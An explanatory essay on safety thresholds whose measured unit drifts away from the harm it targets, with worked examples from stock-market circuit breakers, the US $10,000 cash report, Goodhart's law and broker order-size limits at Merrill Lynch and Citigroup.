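# Safety thresholds whose unit stops tracking the harm

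## What a safety threshold measures and how it can stop tracking harm

A safety threshold is a number at which a rule begins to apply. People who cross it must stop, file a report, ask for permission or admit an inspector. Aviation regulators set one for the age of airline pilots, stock exchanges for the fall in prices that halts trading, and legislators for the amount of computation used to train an AI model. None of these numbers measures the harm that the rule is meant to prevent, which in the case of the pilot age limit is crashes.

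The *index variable* is the quantity in which a rule-maker writes the limit, such as years of age. The *target harm* is the bad outcome the limit is meant to prevent, such as a crash. They need separate names because the index variable can stop tracking the target harm. The *conversion factor* is how much target harm goes with one unit of the index variable in a given case at a given time. A limit *over-triggers* when it catches cases that are not dangerous, and *under-triggers* when it misses cases that are.

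### Why rule-makers use a stand-in

A 1959 US rule barred people from piloting commercial airliners after they turned sixty. The legal scholar Colin Diver used it in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) to compare different ways of writing the same policy. Suppose the rule-maker wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The rule could ban any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk", which is close to that aim. It could instead use tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors, or it could just set an age limit of sixty.

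Diver judges these drafts by their transparency (whether everyone reads the words alike), their accessibility (whether people can apply them without much trouble) and their congruence (whether the results match the policy). The age-sixty rule is completely transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should not. "Unreasonable risk" seems faithful to the policy, but different officials will interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but using them takes a great deal of work. Adding exceptions does not avoid these problems. If the regulator exempts robust pilots in their sixties, somebody has to define "robust". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a weightlifting and running test is clear but has little to do with flying.

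A stand-in for harm is easy to check and hard to dispute. Arguably its most important advantage is that it is available before the harm occurs. A count of crashes would measure the harm exactly, but it wouldn't help decide who should fly tomorrow. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the AI limits on much the same grounds. They argue that a developer can easily calculate training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) and estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders can verify it.

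### A simple model

Let $x$ be the amount of the index variable in some case, $k$ the conversion factor and $H$ the expected target harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Then

$H = kx$.

The rule-maker fixes the limit at $x^*$. The most harm that a case can carry while staying within the limit is therefore

$H^* = kx^*$.

The rule-maker chooses $x^*$, which stays fixed until someone amends the rule. But the tolerated harm $H^*$ also depends on the conversion factor, which is a fact about the world, and changes in proportion whenever that factor changes.

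In an invented example, a town lets workshops store up to 1,000 litres of solvent without a fire inspection. When the council passes the rule, each litre adds £2 a year to expected fire damage, so the expected damage from a workshop at the limit is £2,000 a year, which the council accepts. Then builders put up flats next door. A fire would now do twice the damage, so $k$ doubles to £4 and the figure for a workshop at the limit rises to £4,000. A workshop with 800 litres now has an expected damage of £3,200, well above what the council meant to accept, but it still isn't inspected, so the limit under-triggers. The council would have to lower the limit to 500 litres to get back to £2,000.

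Suppose instead that there are no flats, and that manufacturers make the solvent less flammable, so that $k$ halves to £1. The tolerated harm at the limit falls to £1,000. A workshop with 1,500 litres must be inspected, even though its risk is £1,500, which the council originally tolerated. The limit over-triggers, and it would have to be 2,000 litres to match the council's original intention.

Real harm seldom grows in direct proportion to the units measured. When the relationship is curved, $k$ can stand for the harm at the limit divided by the units at the limit, and the reasoning about $H^*$ still holds. The model also describes only one case at a time. If the number of workshops doubles, the town's total risk roughly doubles, even though $k$ is unchanged and every owner is following the rules.

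A single $k$ may also combine several conversion factors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats an AI model's capability as an imperfect proxy for its risk, and training compute as a proxy one step further removed. For a compute threshold, $k$ is then harm per unit of capability times capability per unit of compute. A change in either factor changes $k$, unless an opposite change in the other cancels it.

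### Four failures that need no evasion

The council may have misjudged the conversion factor at the outset. If a litre carried £5 of expected damage all along, the rule allowed £5,000 of expected damage from its first day, and the right limit was 400 litres. This is a calibration error, which the council can fix by correcting the number.

*Drift* is a change in the conversion factor $k$ while the limit stays the same, as when the flats went up. The original number was right, and a corrected one will be right only until $k$ changes again. Someone who finds that the limit now allows too much harm cannot tell drift from bad calibration without knowing what $k$ used to be. The distinction matters because bad calibration can be fixed with one amendment, whereas drift requires remeasuring $k$ regularly.

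Conversion factors can also differ between cases at the same time. Suppose a litre of solvent carries £6 of expected damage in a wooden workshop and £1 in a concrete one. To hold expected damage to £2,000, the limit would have to be about 333 litres for the wooden workshop and 2,000 for the concrete one, so no single limit suits both. If the council lowers the common limit, inspectors will visit more of the wooden workshops that need inspecting, but also more concrete ones that don't. The pilot rule has the same defect, because two sixty-year-olds can pose very different risks. Separate limits for wood and concrete would help, but each added category makes the rule harder to apply, which is Diver's trade-off again.

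A *coverage gap* is harm that arises by a route the index variable does not count at all. A workshop may hold no solvent and a shed full of gas cylinders. To include it the model needs another term,

$H = kx + u$,

where $u$ is the harm from uncounted sources. For this workshop $x$ is zero, and the council could cut the limit to a single litre without catching it. A gap can widen for years, say because gas becomes cheaper than solvent, while $k$ for solvent holds perfectly steady.

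### Gaming

These failures all occur without anyone trying to get round the rule. *Gaming* means changing conduct so that the count falls but the harm does not fall with it. Suppose an owner holds 1,800 litres, which at the original £2 a litre carry £3,600 of expected damage. Selling half the stock is compliance, because it cuts the count to 900 and the expected damage to £1,800. Replacing the stock with 900 litres of a concentrate twice as flammable is gaming, because the count still falls to 900 but the expected damage stays at £3,600.

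In the model, the concentrate doubles $k$, as the flats did. An owner can also game the threshold by replacing solvent with gas, which moves harm from $kx$ to $u$. Gaming therefore differs from drift and from a coverage gap in the reason for the change, not in the arithmetic. An owner who buys the concentrate because it cleans better, and would have bought it without the rule, is contributing to drift.

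### Goodhart's law and its variants

Discussions of measures that go wrong usually start from Goodhart's law. The law comes from Charles Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies as the first reference to it. The law holds that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* attributes the more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997.

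Goodhart was thinking of pressure from a central bank. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that around 1970 economists at the Bank of England found a fairly stable relation between the stock of money, incomes and interest rates. This finding was one of the Bank's arguments for dropping its direct controls on lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Over the next two years its preferred measure, broad money (which includes interest-bearing deposits), grew far faster than the relation implied. Goodhart attributes much of this to the new policy. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered rates so high that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again.

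*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an everyday example. Sales of wedding rings may predict births a year or so later. But a government that rationed rings to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

These stories involve different mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort into four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their account, a regulator has a goal, $G$, but can see only a proxy, $M$, and accepts whatever scores above a cut-off on $M$.

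The *regressional* variant arises from noise alone, so it affects every inexact measure. If $M$ equals $G$ plus random error, the cases with the highest scores tend to have both a high $G$ and a positive error. When $G$ and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a case that scores 10 points above average on $M$ is, on average, only 5 points above average on $G$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are not reliably the best.

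In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes cases outside the range in which the relation was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the relation between reading and damage changes in the winds that do the most damage.

The *causal* variant arises when the regulator's own action changes the relation. If someone uses a map of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and builds enough of them, the windmills slow the wind and make the map inaccurate. Rationing wedding rings is another example, and so is much of the British monetary episode, according to Goodhart's own explanation.

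The *adversarial* variant, or gaming, requires other people with aims of their own. The standard example, which may be legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Goodhart's later work takes up this variant. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who publishes a scoring formula and people who then alter their own data at a known cost. Suppose the formula gives an input the weight $\beta$, and altering it by an amount $a$ costs $ca^2/2$. Each person then alters the input by $\beta/c$, so heavier weights attract more manipulation, and every score rises by $\beta^2/c$. Because the rise is the same for everyone, the statistician can subtract it and recover accurate predictions, but people still pay for manipulation that gains them nothing. The correction depends on knowing what manipulation costs, and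 a regulator facing firms with private and very different costs has no uniform amount to subtract.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure misses the goal by a very wide margin. If the gap between measure and goal has a long tail of these misses, pushing harder on the measure can harm the goal. In milder cases, the extra effort is useless.

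### Why Goodhart's law covers only part of the subject

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimisation causes, so drift falls outside the definition. The builders of the flats doubled $k$ as a by-product of housing people, without selecting workshops by their solvent or trying to get under a limit. Rising prices change what a fixed sum buys in the same incidental way. In AI, better training methods gradually reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, which Heim and Koessler distinguish from "active circumvention".

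Bad calibration also needs no optimiser. Coverage gaps and differences between cases are borderline. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss goals with causes that the metric misses, and their regressional variant is entirely about noise in a proxy, but a shed of gas cylinders is dangerous whether or not anyone is optimising the litres of solvent stored. A regulator can use audits and penalties to deter gaming, but these do nothing about drift, and a perfect record of compliance is no evidence that the limit still holds harm to the intended level.

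One way to separate drift from gaming is to look at places where the limit does not apply. If expected damage per litre has also doubled in a neighbouring town that has no solvent rule, gaming cannot account for the change there, and probably accounts for little of it at home. Goodhart's law grew out of a similar comparison. In 1972–74, Goodhart recalls, the statistical relations for money became unreliable in most developed countries, but the worst breakdown almost always involved the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. The general loss of reliability looks like drift, and the extra breakdown in the chosen measures is the part that the law describes. The comparison is loose, since central banks may have tended to choose measures that were unusually exposed to the changes then under way in banking.

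## Fixed numbers while prices rise: stock-market halts and cash reports

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of the share prices of thirty large US companies, fell by 508 points, or 22.6%. By the middle of the next day, heavy selling had stopped trading in many individual shares. Several options and futures exchanges had suspended business without coordinating, and there were rumours that some clearing houses, which settle trades, had failed. A presidential task force recommended planning trading halts in advance. In October 1988 the markets adopted "circuit breakers", which would stop all US trading in shares, share options and index futures for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below its previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400.

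According to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, these halts were meant to replace the improvised closures that happen when buyers disappear. They were not an attempt to hold prices up. The target harm was therefore a disorderly breakdown of trading, and the index variable was points on the Dow. The conversion factor combined the percentage fall that one point represented with the risk of a breakdown at a given percentage fall.

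### How the triggers drifted

A fixed number of points is a smaller percentage of a higher index. Levitt (1998), in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, puts the Dow at 2,137 on 19 October 1988. At that level, the trading-halt triggers of 250 and 400 points equalled falls of about 12% and 19%. By July 1996 share prices had risen, and the same triggers equalled falls of only 4.5% and 7%.

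The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), whose members head the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures regulator, had proposed the two triggers in May 1988 and expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12% and 20%. But the triggers did not change for more than eight years. The first significant change, which the SEC and the futures regulator approved in July 1996, halved the length of the halts but kept the same point levels. In November, the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported the SEC's latest appeal to the exchanges. By then, a fall of 4.1% was enough to stop trading. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points at the start of 1997.

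| Date | First trigger | Fall it stood for | Later trigger | Fall it stood for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points | 12% | 400 points | 19% |
| July 1996 | 250 points | 4.5% | 400 points | 7% |
| November 1996 | 250 points | 4.1% | 400 points | 6.6% |
| Early 1997, after the increase | 350 points | 5.4% | 550 points | 8.5% |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 points | 4.5% | 550 points | 7.1% |

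The 1997 increase was a rescaling, meaning a new number in the same unit. It fell well short of restoring the original 12%, which would have taken a first trigger of about 780 points. Prices kept rising, and within nine months the new trigger was down to 4.5%, the level that had worried regulators in July 1996.

Meanwhile, a fall of a given percentage had become less dangerous. On 20 October 1987, trading of 608 million shares stretched the systems of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to their limits. Levitt testified that in 1997 the exchange handled 1.2 billion shares in a day without coming close to straining its systems. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets also points to faster settlement and stronger reserve funds at the clearing houses. Even a trigger that had kept pace with the index at 12% might therefore have been too low by 1997.

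The threshold in a lesser-known NYSE rule drifted further from its original percentage. The rule restricted index arbitrage (trading baskets of shares against index futures to profit from gaps between their prices) whenever the Dow moved 50 points in a day. Fifty points was about 2.5% of the index when the exchange proposed the rule in February 1988, but less than 0.7% in early 1998. The proposal allowed the exchange to adjust the figure to maintain the 2.5%, but the exchange never did, and by 1998 the restriction was taking effect more than once per trading day on average.

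Anyone watching only how often the rule applied could easily have missed this drift. In 1991 the exchange defended the 50-point figure by saying it came into play only about twice a month. Although 50 points was a smaller percentage of the index each year, the number of times the restriction took effect fell from 20 in 1991 to 16 in 1992 and 9 in 1993, presumably because the markets were calmer. It then jumped to 30 in 1994.

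A companion rule gives a more direct measure of over-triggering. Whenever S&P 500 futures (contracts on an index of 500 large companies) fell 12 points, the exchange diverted computerised orders for large baskets of shares into a separate file for five minutes and checked whether sellers badly outnumbered buyers. This happened 37 times in 1997. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets reports that in the ten years after 1988, no check revealed an imbalance large enough to justify halting trading in any share.

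### The halts of 27 October 1997

The market-wide halts were first used on 27 October 1997, when worries about financial turmoil in Asia set off heavy selling in New York. The Dow reached the 350-point trigger at 2:36 p.m. It was down 4.54%, a decline it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index had lost 550 points, which triggered a one-hour halt. Since the market normally closed at 4:00, this ended the day's trading. The Dow finished 7.18% down, so trading would not have stopped if the triggers had been set at their 1988 percentages.

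SEC staff interviewed traders at the twelve most active brokers and three large fund groups. Every firm said that the first trigger was too low. None reported panic selling by its customers or a shortage of cash or capital, and most had waited for the halt to end. Many of these traders disliked halts on principle, so their opinion alone is weak evidence, but the trading data support it. Over 82% of the S&P 500 shares listed on the NYSE were trading again within four minutes of the reopening. Gaps between buying and selling prices had widened, but the staff found no chaotic pricing and judged that the market could still absorb sales in an orderly way. Prices fell further the next morning and then rallied, and the Dow closed up 4.71%.

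Stopping an orderly market caused some losses. One firm lost an estimated $1 million or more because it could not close out an options position before the market closed early. Traders told the staff that such losses could have been severe across many firms if the early close had come on a day when large numbers of options expired. Some also blamed the closure for the next day's falls abroad, including a 14% fall in Hong Kong. The staff thought the closure might have contributed, but foreign markets had also dropped after earlier US falls without a trading halt.

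### Whether a nearby trigger speeds up selling

A trigger might even cause the disorder it is meant to prevent, if traders who see a halt coming rush to sell before it starts. Traders and regulators call this the magnet effect. It would rarely arise with a trigger at 12%, but once the trigger has drifted down to 4.5%, the market can get close to it on an ordinary bad day.

The evidence is mixed on whether the 350-point trigger sped up selling as the market approached it. Several firms told SEC staff that customers who had bought earlier in the day held back as the trigger neared, and a few said that institutions sold more. S&P 500 shares fell by 0.03% a minute between 1:03 and 2:35 p.m., compared with 0.01% a minute during the morning. But at 1:59 the Dow came within seven points of the trigger and then recovered by about 70 points, which is hard to explain if the trigger was strongly driving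 sales. The steepest one-minute fall of the last stretch came around 2:16, twenty minutes before the halt. Trading volume also did not rise noticeably just before the halt, though it should have if investors were rushing to get out.

The evidence for a magnet effect is stronger at 550 points. After trading resumed, S&P 500 shares fell by 0.10% a minute, ten times the morning's rate, and the Dow lost over 200 points in 24 minutes. The average gap between quoted buying and selling prices was 0.46% of the share price, compared with 0.31% on 23 October, the staff's comparison day. Nearly all the firms said the trigger had exerted a strong pull. Some selling apparently moved into index futures, where orders went through faster in the little time left, and share prices followed the futures down.

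Even so, the fall did not steadily accelerate, and it slowed slightly just before the trigger. Firms that traded by computer model said they had not built the halts into their models and could not have done so in an afternoon. A falling market may also speed up for reasons unrelated to the halts, and the staff declined to draw a firm conclusion from a single day. The firms also could not separate the effect of nearing the trigger from the effect of expecting an early close. A trader who expects a half-hour pause can sell afterwards, but one who expects the market to close for the day has to sell now or hold the shares overnight. The prospect of an early close may have caused the rush to sell, in which case a trigger at the same level followed by a reopening would have done less harm.

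The NYSE's 1991 review of its 50-point rule is similarly ambiguous. It reported no magnet effect but found that short-term volatility increased as the Dow approached the trigger.

### From points to percentages

In April 1998 the SEC (1998) approved new triggers at falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, which the exchanges would convert into points every quarter. This re-indexing changed the unit as well as the number. The new rules also made an early close much less likely. A 10% fall would stop trading for an hour before 2:00 p.m., for half an hour between 2:00 and 2:30, and not at all after that. A 20% fall would end trading for the day only if it came at or after 2:00, while a 30% fall would do so at any time. Levitt had told the Senate that triggers of 10% and 20% would have taken effect in only two episodes since 1915, the crashes of October 1929 and October 1987.

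A limit set as a percentage doesn't drift as the index rises, but the danger of a given percentage fall can still change. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the market fell 9% and rebounded without reaching the 10% trigger. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts that in 2012 the Commission lowered the triggers to 7%, 13% and 20%, to suit high-speed electronic trading, and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. The exchanges now recalculate the triggers daily. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes if they come before 3:25 p.m., and a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The Commission made these levels permanent in March 2022.

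The first trigger is now close to the size of the October 1997 fall, which SEC staff had thought too small to justify closing the market. The trigger is compatible with that view because the consequences of reaching it have changed too. A false alarm that halts trading for 15 minutes is much less disruptive than one that closes the market for the rest of the day, so it makes sense to accept more of them.

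The 7% trigger halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The NYSE argued that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence on this inconclusive but saw no sign that the halts had done harm.

### The $10,000 cash report

Rising prices have had the same effect on a limit that nobody has adjusted. US banks, casinos and money services businesses (such as firms that transmit money) must file a report whenever a customer's cash transactions in one day exceed $10,000. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, and investigators search them for signs of money laundering, drug trafficking, fraud and tax evasion. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required reports that would be highly useful to law enforcement but did not set a threshold, and the Treasury chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation.

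The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. The unchanged reporting limit had therefore lost about 86% of its value. Had it kept pace with inflation, businesses would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year from 2014 to 2023. Doubling it to $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports in 2023, because so many transactions are only a little over the limit.

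Businesses filed 167 million reports in those ten years. The annual number rose 62%, from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, and inflation probably explains only part of the increase. Banks' software has become better at adding up a customer's transactions over a day, which produces more reports, while the spread of card payments has tended to reduce the number.

FinCEN estimates that each report takes about eight minutes. From that, GAO calculated an average cost of $3.40 per report, or about $71 million for all reports in 2023. Some banks and credit unions put the cost at $10 to $81 per report, which would total about $210 million to $1.7 billion a year. They have an interest in a high estimate, but they also say FinCEN's figure leaves out staff reviews.

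Agencies open few of the reports. They used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of those filed over the ten years. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. Counting both routes, law enforcement accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. Access is only a rough measure of use. At one agency, loading a page that draws on several sources counts as access even if nobody reads the cash report on it. An investigator can also learn something from the portal's list of search results without opening a report, which leaves no record of access.

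### Law enforcement's case for keeping the figure

Six federal law enforcement agencies objected to a higher limit in the GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). They argued mainly that fewer reports would mean fewer chances to connect a suspect with money, accounts or accomplices. Some officials said they had used reports on smaller sums to investigate terrorism, fraud and money laundering. In the accompanying survey, an estimated 67% of the agencies' investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used cash reports between 2015 and 2018, and 39% had found them very useful.

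These answers are compatible with the low access figures. Investigators search the reports for the names of people they are already investigating, so most reports will go unread, and nobody can tell in advance which ones an investigator will need. A report may also deter crime without anyone opening it. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the rule and change their behaviour to avoid it, for instance by splitting deposits, which can expose them in other ways.

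The officials also argued in 2020 that a large cash transaction becomes more suspicious as customers move to electronic payments. If they are right, two changes since 1972 have had opposite effects on the chance that a $10,000 cash transaction involves crime. Inflation has lowered it by making $10,000 a smaller sum, while the decline of cash has raised it. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would correct only for the first change. It is unclear how far the two offset each other, but $10,000 has lost six-sevenths of its value, so the decline of cash would need to have a large effect to cancel out that of inflation.

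Agencies that receive the reports do not pay for them, so one would expect them to want more. In GAO's 2024 survey, an estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought a higher limit would hurt their ability to fight crime, and 52% thought a lower one would help. Yet 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports, which banks file when a transaction looks improper, whether it is above or below $10,000. The tax service's criminal investigation arm, which opposes any increase in the limit, traced an average of about 35 cases a year to cash reports from 2020 to 2022. That is very few compared with some 20 million filings a year, but it excludes cases in which a report helped an existing investigation.

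### Whether the original number was right

Adjusting a limit for rising prices restores its original level relative to prices, which is an improvement only if that level was better than the current, lower one. One way to find out is to examine the cases that the current limit catches but the adjusted one would let through.

For the trading halts, these are one-day falls of between roughly 4.5% and 12%. The Dow fell 6.91% on 13 October 1989 without setting off a halt, and 7.18% on 27 October 1997, when it did set one off. SEC staff described both falls as price corrections, and in 1997 they found no danger of the disorderly closures the halts were designed to prevent. Two days are not many, but together with the traders' unanimous view they make a good case that the triggers of 1996 and 1997 were too low. They do not show that 12% was right. Regulators later chose 10% when they could have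 returned to 12%, and they lowered the trigger again after 2010.

Adjusting the cash-report limit for inflation would have raised it from $10,000 to about $73,000 and removed at least nine-tenths of all filings. GAO found that in 2023 agencies accessed about 2.2% of the reports for less than $50,000 and 3.4% of those for more, which suggests that usefulness does not rise steeply with the sum. Combined with the overall access rate, these percentages imply that roughly four-fifths of the reports that agencies opened were for less than $50,000. The adjusted limit would therefore have removed most of the reports that agencies opened, as well as most of those they did not.

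So the access data don't strongly support either figure. Both sides of the dispute can cite them, since the great majority of small reports go unread, but small reports also make up the great majority of those that anyone reads. The data also don't show whether $10,000 was the right figure in 1972. If the Treasury set it too high, inflation would at first have improved the limit by lowering its real value, which may or may not have since fallen below the best level.

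The type of business filing a report was a better guide to whether agencies would access it than the sum involved. Agencies accessed 9.8% of recent reports from money services businesses, compared with 2.7% of those from banks and other deposit-takers. Reports involving grocery shops, restaurants and petrol stations, which routinely handle a lot of cash, had some of the lowest access rates, at under 2%. FinCEN already requires some money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026).

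GAO therefore advised FinCEN to study which reports agencies leave unopened, and then to reduce their number by raising the limit or exempting more customers, rather than simply restoring the 1972 figure. FinCEN agreed. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering whether to raise reporting thresholds for banks and whether to take account of how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

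## Share counts, dollar value and trading volume as limits on orders

The trading-halt triggers and the cash-report limit took years to drift from the harms they were meant to track. A limit on the number of shares in an order can be far too loose for one company and too tight for another at the same time, because share prices and trading volumes differ so much between companies.

Brokers' computers check each order before it goes to an exchange and refuse any above a set size. These pre-trade limits exist mainly to catch mistakes, such as an extra zero or a faulty program. The SEC's market access rule has required brokers in the US to run such checks since July 2011. According to *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), a joint statement by Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq, the rule aims to keep out erroneous orders that might endanger the broker's finances, those of other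 firms, or the integrity of the markets. The rule therefore targets at least two harms, a loss to the firm and a disrupted market, which grow with different quantities.

### Three units for the size of an order

A broker can set the limit as a number of shares, a dollar value, or a fraction of *average daily volume*, the number of a company's shares traded on a typical day. For an order of $n$ shares at price $p$, in a company with average daily volume $V$, the three measures are $n$, $np$ and $n/V$.

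Dollar value tracks the firm's loss. If a firm buys $n$ shares at price $p$ by mistake and the price falls by a fraction $d$ before it can sell them, it loses $npd$. The fraction of daily volume tracks disruption to the market. The market can usually absorb a hundredth of a day's trading without much trouble, but an order to sell several days' volume uses up the buyers at the current price, and the remaining shares sell at lower and lower prices. The two harms are connected, because $d$ tends to be larger when the order is a larger fraction of daily volume.

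A dollar limit and a volume limit cannot replace each other. A $2 million limit would allow an order equal to 0.02% of a day's trading in a company whose shares trade $10 billion a day, but equal to the whole day's trading in one whose shares trade $2 million a day. A limit of 1% of daily volume would allow a $100 million order in the first company and a $20,000 order in the second.

A share count tracks neither harm well, because the loss per share depends on the share's price and the disruption depends on how many others are trading, and both vary from company to company. But the computer can check a share count using only the order. To check dollar value, it also needs a current price, and to check the fraction of volume, it needs a record of past trading.

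Suppose a broker caps orders at 10,000 shares. At $20 a share the cap allows an order of $200,000, and if the price climbs to $200 it allows $2 million. The company then splits its stock ten for one, replacing each $200 share with ten $20 shares, and the cap again allows $200,000. Suppose also that a million shares trade each day before the split and ten million after it.

| | Share price | Value of 10,000 shares | Fraction of daily volume |
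|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $20 | $200,000 | 1% |
| After the price rises | $200 | $2 million | 1% |
| After the split | $20 | $200,000 | 0.1% |

The price rise made the cap ten times looser as a limit on the firm's loss but didn't change it as a limit on disruption. The split then returned the loss limit to its original level and made the disruption limit ten times stricter. A risk manager who checked only the dollar value would think the cap was back where it started.

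### Merrill Lynch's limits

In September 2016 the broker Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle SEC charges that its order limits were too high to stop mistakes, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm allowed up to 5 million shares in one order for a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, which is about 63 days of trading. Some of its other trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which the firm cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. The SEC counted at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

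SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* (2016), a legal blog's summary of the case, lists four checks that Merrill Lynch applied to orders, covering the number of shares, the dollar value, the price and duplicate orders. None of the four compared an order with the stock's usual volume. In July 2011, most orders from the unit that served institutions faced a $250 million limit and share limits that ranged from 5 million to 25 million.

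One of the worst errors came on 17 May 2013, when a Merrill Lynch trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum at whatever price the market offered, with less than a minute of trading left. The trader feared that part of the order had stuck in the firm's system and added another 150,000 shares, using an aggressive algorithm. The price fell from $90.24 to $0.01 in the last second of trading, and the exchanges later cancelled every trade at or below $87.56.

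The first order was for about 12% of Anadarko's average daily volume, which implies that some 3.3 million shares traded on a typical day. A 5-million-share limit was therefore about one and a half days' trading in Anadarko, compared with 63 days' in the thinly traded stock in the SEC's example. A limit of a tenth of daily volume would be about 330,000 shares for Anadarko and 7,900 for the thinly traded stock, so no single share count suits both.

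But the main problem was that the limit of five million shares was too high, even for Anadarko. Changing the unit to dollars wouldn't have helped, because the firm already had a $250 million limit, and the 400,000-share order was worth only about $36 million at $90.24 a share. Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq found that certain desks had set both their share and dollar limits too high to be reasonably expected to stop errors without further controls. This looks more like bad calibration from the start than drift. According to SEC Actions, the firm's periodic reviews confirmed that the controls were working as designed but never considered whether the thresholds were low enough to be effective.

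A limit on the fraction of daily volume might not have protected Anadarko's price either. Twelve per cent of a day's volume is a large but plausible order, and a broker could have sold it gradually. It equals about 47 minutes of average trading, but the trader sent it in the last minute. Speed was also the problem in September 2012, when a customer asked Merrill Lynch to spread an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco over the day and another of the firm's traders sent it to the market all at once. The price jumped 4% in under two seconds. The size of the order was correct, so any size limit low enough to stop the mistake would also have stopped the trade the customer wanted, unless the firm set a separate, lower limit for orders that go to the market immediately.

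### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broking firm entered the right number in the wrong unit. Two regulators later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, and each described the incident in detail in a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and large investment firms.

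The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for dollar value and another for the number of index units, each representing a small holding in every stock in the index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Since one unit was worth $7,684.40, this created a basket of orders in 349 stocks worth about $444 billion.

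One field on the screen would normally have shown the order's true value, but a price feed was down and the software used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked like the figure the trader expected, so the trader carried on. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were about blocks that traders could not override, but the trader could dismiss all the others with one click. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it did not state the total because of the missing prices. The trader dismissed the warnings without reading them all. A final box showed that orders worth about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

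By this stage the blocks had removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. Seven more, worth $7 billion, failed because of missing data and closed markets. The remaining orders, worth $189 billion, went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in slices over the rest of the day. Other automatic checks suspended most of these orders during execution. The trader spotted the error and cancelled the basket at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending it, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

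Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3.4% of the value it had sold.

The firm had limits in all three units, but it enforced them very differently:

| What the limit counted | Blocked the order | Only warned the trader | Block after the incident |
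|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, per stock | 200 million | – | no change reported |
| Dollar value, per stock | $2 billion | $50 million | $250 million |
| Dollar value, whole basket | none | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Fraction of average daily volume, per stock | none | 30% | 95% |

Dollars were a suitable unit for limiting the firm's loss, but the FCA judged the $2 billion block too high to be effective. The block also applied to one stock at a time, so a basket of 349 orders could have totalled $698 billion without any of them exceeding $2 billion. Even the new limit of $250 million per stock would allow a basket of $87 billion, so the separate limit on the total is important. Citigroup's New York desk had had a limit on the total since 2013.

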